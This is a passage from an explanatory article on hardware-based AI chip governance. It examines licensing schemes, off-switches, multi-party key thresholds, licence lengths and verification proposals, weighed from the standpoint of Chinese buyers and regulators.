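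The designers would publish the guarantee processor's circuits and software so that every party could examine them. The power to change the rules could belong to the chip's owner alone, to a group of states, or to some arrangement in between. If the rules could change, the processor might require an update every three months and block the chip if it didn't receive one.

Some versions would also require a licence. The four authors accept that requiring a licence for all use amounts to a remote off-switch. They add that it is the only reliable kind, since an owner could block any stop signal sent to a chip. To limit its effect, they suggest a "baseline ruleset", a minimum set of uses that would still be permitted after a licence ends. For example, a chip might always be allowed to work in a small cluster or to run a particular approved model.

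If someone found a security flaw in a permanent minimum, nobody could force owners to install a fix. Petrie and Aarne also find it hard to choose the level, because a generous minimum would weaken enforcement and a very small one would be almost worthless to the buyer.

Dalrymple's original idea would also have limited what later rules could contain, so that no future majority could make the chips report to the authorities. The four authors concluded that early versions probably could not do this, because someone would first have to define "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to detect them, then write a permanent layer of firmware without mistakes. They also doubted that those with power over the rules would agree to limit that power. At least at first, Chinese buyers would therefore not get this guarantee, which is probably the one they would value most.

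The enclosure creates a different problem, because a buyer who tried to open it to look for a backdoor would trigger its defenses. These would erase the chip's secret keys and, in some versions, destroy the chip. The design keeps this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers could probably defeat even the best enclosures now available.

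Buyers might also ask who is behind the design. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work, and *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) lists Ammann and Dalrymple as ARIA staff. This gives a Chinese buyer good reason to want the published design rather than the authors' word, though it is no sign of bad faith.

| Design | Who holds the keys | What the buyer can inspect | If contact is lost | Main fear that remains |
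|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS security module | The manufacturer or a regulator | The chip's signed reports, and any published test results | The chip stops when its licence lapses | A dormant power that officials use later |
| Offline licensing | One or more regulators; the manufacturer for firmware | Its licences and remaining allowance | The chip halts when the allowance runs out | The manufacturer could replace the rules |
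| Embedded off-switch | One authority or a group | The block design, if published | The chip halts within days, or at once after a power cut | Refusal, or permanent loss of the keys |
| Flexible guarantees | Anyone from the owner to a group of states | The open processor, its rules and sample chips | Depends on the rules: it may continue, do less or stop | A majority that rewrites the rules |

### Three of five keys

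Suppose a Chinese company buys a cluster whose chips run at no more than 60% of their full computing rate. The manufacturer, the US government, the Chinese government, Singapore and Switzerland each hold one key, and any three of them together can change the limit.

To lower the limit to 30%, someone writes a new settings file and asks the key holders to sign it. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure, the guarantee processor computes the file's fingerprint and checks each signature against its list of public keys. It ignores signatures from keys that aren't on the list and counts each holder only once. It needs three valid signatures to adopt the new limit, and with fewer it keeps the old one.

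Under this scheme, no holder can change the limit alone. Even the manufacturer and the US government together would need one more signature, so Washington could not slow the cluster by giving Nvidia a secret order. This improves on Clipper, in which agencies of one government held both parts of each key.

A coalition still can. There are ten possible groups of three, and if the manufacturer always follows Washington, the two need only one more signature. China would refuse. If Singapore and Switzerland each had a 10% chance of giving in to pressure, independently of each other, the chance that at least one would sign is

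1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

Requiring four signatures would cut this to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, because both would have to sign. But any two holders could then block every change, so the manufacturer and the US government could together refuse to raise the limit again or to approve a security fix.

If a change needs k of n signatures, any k holders can make it and any n − k + 1 can block it. Blocking a change is fairly harmless when a limit stays in force until someone changes it, but blocking the renewal of an expiring licence shuts the chips down. If renewing the cluster's licence took four of the five signatures, the manufacturer and the US government could stop every chip by not signing.

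The buyer would therefore want a high threshold for tightening the limit and a low one for renewing the licence. Petrie and Aarne's scheme allows different thresholds for different decisions. If two signatures were enough for renewal, the chips would stop only if four holders refused. A regulator would object that China and one sympathetic state could then keep a cluster running however its owner misused it. No threshold removes this conflict, because the power to refuse renewal, which protects the public from a dishonest owner, could also be used against an honest one.

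The majority might also change the voting rules. Petrie and Aarne allow an update to change the list of key holders or the number of signatures required, so three holders could remove the Chinese government's key and then do as they liked. The buyer would need a higher threshold for such changes, or a ban on them built into the hardware.

Finally, the five keys would not stop Nvidia from slowing the chips through the GPU's ordinary firmware, without changing the official limit, if Nvidia alone still signed that firmware. Nvidia could also refuse to repair the chips.

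### How long a licence should last

Longer licences give the buyer more time to respond if the key holders stop renewing them. Suppose a company loses $2 million for each day its cluster is idle and needs 60 days to install other hardware. If the key holders renew the licence to its full length whenever half of it has gone, the company will have at least half a licence left when renewals stop. A 120-day licence would therefore give it enough time to replace the hardware before the cluster goes idle.

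| Licence length | Least warning | Company's greatest loss | Longest that a misused cluster could keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 4 days | $112 million | 8 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | $90 million | 30 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | $30 million | 90 days |
| 120 days | 60 days | None | 120 days |

In the threshold model, a longer licence reduces L, so the buyer can accept a higher chance of a shutdown. But a regulator who found the buyer's cluster training a dangerous model might have to wait months for it to stop. Petrie and Aarne note that DeepSeek trained V3 in 56 days, so a company with 60 days left on its licence could finish a similar run after the key holders refused to renew it.

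The hardware may also limit how often licences can be renewed. In Petrie's firmware design, a chip might record used licences in fuses, each of which it can burn only once, and it might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 50 fuses, used one for each licence, and worked for five years, its licences would have to last more than 36 days on average.

Petrie and Aarne propose making short licences less of a burden with a "data diode", a link that carries data in only one direction. It could deliver new licences to an isolated data centre every day without letting any information out. This would not work with the embedded off-switch, because its blocks must first send out their random numbers. A data diode also would not lengthen the warning if the licences stopped coming.

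### Checking a rival's chips without a switch

Some proposals from 2025 and 2026 avoid part of this conflict by giving outsiders information instead of control. They concern treaties between rival states, each of which wants proof that the other is complying.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, describes a method in which data centres keep logs of what their chips do. Inspectors would then repeat a sample of the work on hardware that both sides trust and compare the results. Much of the trust would then rest on a few machines, which the two sides could build or examine together, instead of on hundreds of thousands of chips. Because the content of the work may be secret, MIRI also wants methods that do not expose it.

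The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative technology, some of them on existing hardware, though others would need major investment. Software alone is unlikely to be enough. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* finds that zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, require far too much computation for AI work at present.

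Treaty designers still propose ways to stop chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include kill switches, three include offline licensing, and two include limits on a chip's computing rate or numerical precision. Treaties would need on-chip meters to enforce limits on computation, but Ansari found that these meters were no closer to ready than hardware off-switches.

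Koopmanschap and Barten expect that states could control any data centre they know about, because in the worst case its operator could cut the power to the whole building. For a buyer, a licence is very different, because Washington could withhold it from across the Pacific, while cutting the power to a building in Shanghai would take the cooperation of people there. Koopmanschap and Barten assessed technical feasibility and set aside sovereignty and commerce, which is where most buyers' objections lie.

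The flexible-guarantee designs can also work without a switch that an outsider controls. If outsiders could only verify claims, the four authors argue, the chips would give governments no coercive power they lacked before. An owner could also make a "binding commitment", a rule it imposes on its own chips and cannot withdraw for a fixed time. For example, a Chinese company and an American company might each agree to stay below the same training limit for 90 days, and each could check the other's promise.

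Such a commitment would suit buyers better than it would suit export control, because only the buyer could extend it. A government that wants to limit Chinese computing power for years would get a promise lasting 90 days. If the buyer refused to extend it, the government could only stop further sales, as before.

### Objections and the designers' replies

With an open guarantee processor, the buyer could see how the official limit works, but the GPU beside it would remain closed. Petrie and Aarne want all traffic to and from the GPU to pass through the processor, which could then treat the GPU as a closed box. The buyer could also use this arrangement to block unexpected messages. It would not stop a hidden timer inside the GPU, which chip inspection might still miss.

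The guarantee processor might itself contain a backdoor. Petrie and Aarne propose comparing random samples with the published design, or using a type of programmable chip whose regular structure makes tampering easier to spot. Another option is to buy three processors from different makers and accept the majority result. They admit that adding processors might give one compromised maker more opportunity for sabotage.

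A published design can still contain deliberate weaknesses. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) cite suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two public encryption standards. They propose that engineers from rival countries justify every design choice to one another and, if necessary, design the parts together from scratch.

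For countries that cannot cooperate even that far, they suggest that each of two blocs supply its own processor, and that the device lock if the processors disagree. Neither bloc could then secretly relax the rules. But either could apparently stop the chip by making its own processor give a different answer, so a buyer afraid of a shutdown might be worse off.

Aarne and Petrie also consider tampering at the factory. They propose thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. For 100 altered devices, it would be only about 10%, but the plan also distributes devices to customers at random, so an attacker could not send all 100 to one Chinese laboratory.

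The key holders might abuse their power, or one government might come to control enough of them. The four authors accept that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse" and say that several major states should have to approve every rule. That helps only if those states are independent, since three close allies might vote together.

A rule would normally apply to every chip, so a government that tightened it would slow its own companies too, whereas a licence can single out one owner. An export limit deliberately treats chips sold abroad differently, which removes most of the protection that a common rule would give Chinese buyers.

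Dependence on suppliers is harder to address, because no arrangement of keys can oblige them to sell. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, three make their fast memory and one makes the most advanced production machines. This concentration helps treaty enforcement because inspectors have few factories to watch. But a Chinese buyer would see the same few companies, most of them in countries allied with Washington, deciding whether it gets replacements.

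A company other than the GPU's maker could supply part of the mechanism. Petrie and Aarne think the network card, which operators can already buy separately from the GPU, is the most promising place for a guarantee processor that outsiders could build. A Chinese company might in principle make the card for a Chinese data centre, but the seller's government would then have to trust that card.

Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers might tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with strong political support. They think duplicating parts for two blocs might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%. On a $280,000 server with eight H800s, that would mean $28,000 instead of $14,000. Keen buyers could probably afford this, but they would be paying for a mechanism that restricts them.

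Delay may be the greater drawback. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a version built into the chip would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of the manufacturer's work to displace older hardware at the leading edge of AI development. They hoped that quicker routes, such as modified network cards, would allow large-scale use by 2027. As of December 2026, no manufacturer is known to have announced a chip with the full design.

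People also disagree about what a trustworthy chip is. CSIS's *Trusted Chips* says attempts to extend the term beyond specialised military and security products have not produced a clear definition. The US government would trust a chip that reliably enforced American rules, but a Chinese agency might refuse the same chip mainly because it enforced them reliably.

### Prototypes and the Chinese response

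Engineers have demonstrated parts of these designs. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype guarantee processor that takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use, but they give no results for it. Wired (2024) reported that in November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, and the security company Mithril Security showed how the security module in an Intel processor could help restrict the use of an AI model. That demonstration controlled software rather than an AI chip.

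The figures for the complete designs, such as the 0.5% of chip area for the off-switch, are estimates from paper designs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours the flexible guarantees but calls them "conceptual hardware modules" and recommends pursuing offline licensing and fixed sets in parallel. Nobody is known to have published a test of shared keys on a working AI cluster, so buyers have no measured rate of false alarms or wrongful shutdowns to consider.

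It is unclear whether anyone has formally offered one of these designs to Chinese buyers or officials. The closest example may be *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers that discusses modifying AI hardware for verification. China's UN membership does not show that its government has taken a position on the idea.

Chinese state media have responded to the general idea with hostility. Two weeks after the CAC's summons, CGTN (2025), the country's international broadcaster, wrote that American chips might already contain features for "license locking" and usage monitoring. It asked whether Washington was overreaching in the name of security. The designers publish their work partly so that suspicious governments can check it, but in August 2025 publication mainly gave Chinese commentators material to quote against chips that nobody had shown to contain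 such a mechanism.
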